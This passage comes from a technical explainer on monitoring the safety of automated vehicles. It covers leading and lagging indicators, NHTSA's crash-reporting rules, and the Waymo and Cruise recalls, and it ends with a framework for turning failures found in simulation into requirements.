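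Waiting for near misses this dramatic would be a slow way to find faults. A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity, with a threshold, that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds in service. The van's safety case claimed that the detector misses a newly visible pedestrian for half a second in at most 2 of 100,000 approaches. The matching indicator is the rate of these misses on the road. Engineers can estimate it from recordings by starting when a pedestrian is plainly visible and working backward to when the pedestrian first came into view.

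Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes and injuries. Leading indicators count things that tend to come before harm, such as near misses and following too closely. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs*, a British study of how a regulator could check performance on the road, recommends using both, because a single measure based on crash statistics is not enough.

Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles in three months and injures pedestrians near parked vehicles at exactly the permitted rate of 5 per 100 million miles. It would injure 2.5 pedestrians on average in that time. If an update doubled the rate, the average would rise to 5, but there would still be about a one in eight chance of seeing two or fewer injuries. Suppose the same cars also pass a million parked vehicles a week and break their speed limit in 1 of every 10,000 passes. An update that doubled this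 rate would raise the weekly count from about 100 to about 200, an increase too large to be due to chance.

A leading indicator is useful only if it is related to harm. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, the European Commission gave the UN's working group on automated driving the results of a study of this relationship in October 2026. Researchers tested several indicators on SHRP2, a large American collection of everyday driving recordings, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They measured how well each indicator distinguished crashes from normal driving. Distance headway, the distance to the vehicle in front, scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832.

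The score is the "area under the curve", which is the probability that an indicator makes a randomly chosen crash look more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Headway's score of 0.883 means it does so about 88% of the time. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1, so both indicators are informative, headway somewhat more so.

With a score of 0.883 for headway, a typical threshold might catch 80% of crashes and also flag 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, there would be about 25,000 false alarms for every crash caught. The score is therefore neither the share of crashes that headway predicts nor the share of alarms that are right. An indicator like this can show that a fleet has begun to follow other cars more closely, but it can't show which drives an engineer should review.

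Another reason for caution is that the recordings are of human drivers, who often crash through inattention, whereas an automated car may crash because it failed to detect something. Headway also shrinks just before any rear-end crash, so a high score may partly reflect a crash that is already under way.

Neither measure works for the pedestrian behind the van. Headway needs a vehicle in front, and *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains that the usual time to collision assumes both road users are moving along the same line. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 mph and is 20 m from the point where a pedestrian will cross. The pedestrian is 2 m to the side of the car's path and walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. The pedestrian will step into the path after 1.3 s and the car will arrive after 1.5 s, but the usual time to collision can't be calculated yet because nobody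 is in the lane. A two-dimensional version predicts both positions and finds the earliest time they overlap, which is about 1.5 s here.

Bärgman, Zhao and Flannagan (2025) point out in *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment* that counting near misses can also mislead because the ratio of near-crashes to severe crashes varies by crash type. The SHRP2 data contain about 115 near-crashes for every severe crash in which a driver runs into the vehicle ahead, but only about 16 for every severe crash in which a driver turns across another's path. Suppose an update prevents 115 near-crashes of the first kind and causes 32 of the second. Near-crashes fall by 83 in total, but severe crashes should rise by one, with one fewer rear-end crash and two more turning crashes. Bärgman and colleagues therefore weight near-crashes by type. They warn that this still assumes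 an automated system reduces near-crashes and severe crashes by the same proportion, when it might avoid fewer of one and cause more of the other.

In April 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* described this kind of monitoring as conceptual and not yet operational. A proposal for the UN rules, listed by UNECE, would refer manufacturers to existing industry documents on metrics. Those documents may help manufacturers choose what to measure, but each manufacturer also has to decide in advance what it will do when an indicator crosses its threshold, so that it can't keep delaying action to collect more data.

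### What companies must report in the United States

American regulators depend heavily on companies' own reports. Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. NHTSA has since cut the requirements back, and in March 2026 it asked for approval to keep collecting the reduced reports for another three years. Under the remaining requirements, described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a crash is reportable only if the driving-automation system was on at some point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

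| Crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the crash involves a strike of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | report | report | five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | report | no report | five days |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car did the striking | report | no report | 15th of the next month |

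Companies no longer have to file a report in months without crashes, update old reports when they have nothing new to add, or duplicate what another company has reported. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,700 involving Level 2 systems. It estimates that reporting will take about 110 companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, or about 175 hours each. According to a later notice, NHTSA received fourteen public comments on the proposal.

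Dropping duplicate reports loses little, but the $1,000 threshold is harder to defend. If a robotaxi brakes for a shadow and the car behind taps its bumper, the company doesn't have to report it, because nobody is hurt, the damage is small and the other car hit the robotaxi. Yet a growing number of such taps would be an early sign of needless braking. Without monthly reports from companies that had no crashes, a regulator also can't easily tell whether a company had no crashes or failed to report them. The reports still leave out the fleets' mileage.

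More importantly, the order covers only crashes, so companies don't have to report a car that nearly hits a child or drives past a stopped school bus without touching anyone.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and wait until it stops signalling. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for these buses but drove on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software also had a goal of keeping clear of priority vehicles, including school buses. An update dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus and move the car to clear the way.

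Each goal was sensible, but nothing ensured that staying stopped took priority. The conflict had existed before the update without causing trouble, so tests of the earlier version would not have revealed it. The side effect resembles the kind DENSO's engineers had warned about, though the recall report does not attribute it to retraining.

The first known event was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, although they already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, slightly less than one per million miles at the two million miles a week that NHTSA (2025) gave for the fleet. It knew of no collisions, so injury statistics would not have revealed the fault.

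The new criterion was that moving out of another vehicle's way must not take priority over waiting for the bus. In the notation used earlier for formal rules, it might read:

always (if the car has stopped for a school bus, and the bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, then the car's speed is zero)

It would need an exception for a police officer who waves the car on.

The correction did not end the violations. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, lawyers for the Austin school district complained that five of the district's 19 recorded violations came after Waymo described its software updates in a letter of 5 November. Those five are weak evidence against the correction, since some cars did not receive it until 17 November. An incident on 12 January 2026 is much stronger evidence that the correction was incomplete.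 According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

This time the missing requirement concerned the assistant, whose mistake could override a car that had correctly stopped. Waymo could limit how often assistants may answer this question wrongly, or require two of them to agree before the car moves, although two people looking at the same unclear picture will probably make some of the same mistakes. (Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, so a comparison with average drivers might have excused the car.)

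In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully in place, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The period after the remedy was much longer than the two months or so before it. The total is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't calculate whether the rate fell.

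Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation and pursue it. The number of times the cars stopped correctly for a bus would be better evidence. If the old software drove on too early at 1 in 1,000 buses (an invented figure), about 3,000 buses without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the new software was better.

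### The Cruise crash of 2023

A correct response to one kind of crash can be disastrous in another. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Pulling over after a crash is usually right, because a stopped car in a traffic lane is a hazard. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so perception was partly at fault. But the car was also not required to stay still unless it could establish that nobody was under it or touching it. Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month and changed the software to keep them stationary in such a crash. A track test could check this with a dummy lying partly under the car. The car would pass if it did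 not move again after its first stop.

Nobody learned whether the correction worked in driverless service, because Cruise never resumed carrying the public without a human driver, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. NHTSA also penalised Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its first reports of the crash. An engineer or regulator who read only those reports would have found nothing to correct, because the crash would have looked like bad luck, after which the car stopped.

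### Closed freeways and flooded roads in 2026

In April 2026 Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed and entered planned construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's safety staff began reviewing six such events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving in the city. On 18 May seven more cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall.

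Waymo said that in the Bay Area events the software had either failed to recognise the zone or given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The first problem requires better perception of closure signs, while the second requires giving the rule against entering closures a higher priority. A test for the second problem could put a slow lorry in the open lane beside an empty closed lane, and fail any car that used the closed lane to pass the lorry.

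The first restriction was too narrow because it covered the city where the events had happened instead of the condition that caused them. Removing freeways from the ODD everywhere was more reliable, though it gave up a useful part of the service. In June Waymo was still developing the permanent software, according to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*, so the suspension was preventing new events and there was no permanent fix to evaluate yet.

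In a related recall, the requirement existed but was too weak. On 20 April an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road, slowed and drove into the water. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars might slow but not stop on faster roads when they detected a lane that could be too flooded to cross. The car had therefore detected the danger, and the new criterion had to require it to stop before the water. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent correction. Such limits help only if someone notices the flood before a car reaches it.

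### Deriving requirements from failures

In each of these cases the developer worked out the missing requirement after the public had met the fault. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, propose a way to do more of this work in simulation. Their framework, published in June and called REAL, starts from a standard formula in requirements engineering:

D, S ⊨ R

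Here D stands for assumptions about the world, S for what the system does and R for the requirement. The formula means that if the assumptions hold and the system behaves as specified, the car meets the requirement. A failure shows that at least one of the three has to change. In the January incident in Austin, for example, the assumption in D that remote assistants answer correctly was false.

The framework has three stages. Engineers first search for simulated scenes in which the car breaks a requirement, and discard those outside the car's intended conditions. They then group the failures by the condition that prevented the car from meeting the requirement, called an obstacle, such as "the pedestrian is too small to detect". Finally, they choose a repair to the training data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirement, and search again.

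Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on a simulated car with a learned pedestrian detector and a simple braking program. The detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes.

| Repair | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Larger model | 17% more accurate, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Retraining with 1,000 examples of children | collisions in the scenes that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
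| Retraining with 50 examples of failures | almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| Clearer requirements | limits on visibility, response time and confidence, with weaker guarantees when the detector is unsure |

They attribute the larger model's late braking to its slower processing, but it took only 1.6 milliseconds longer per image. A car at 30 mph travels about 2 cm in that time, so something else probably contributed. The samples are also small. With 2 collisions in 25 runs, the true collision rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. They tested fog in only five runs for each type of pedestrian, and five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

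The last repair in the table needs the most supervision, because a developer could use it to narrow the ODD until the failures no longer count. Bennaceur and colleagues partly guard against this by deciding which conditions are plausible in service, and they counted the failure in fog in their tests as genuine.

The framework's main contribution is a record that links each failure to the resulting change in an assumption or requirement, which a safety assessor could check. Their experiment doesn't show that the framework finds better repairs than good engineers would have found without it, and they say so. The framework also doesn't guarantee that the process ever finishes. When they changed the model and its thresholds to miss fewer children, the car braked needlessly more often, and a developer who tested only the scenes with children would have counted that version as a success.
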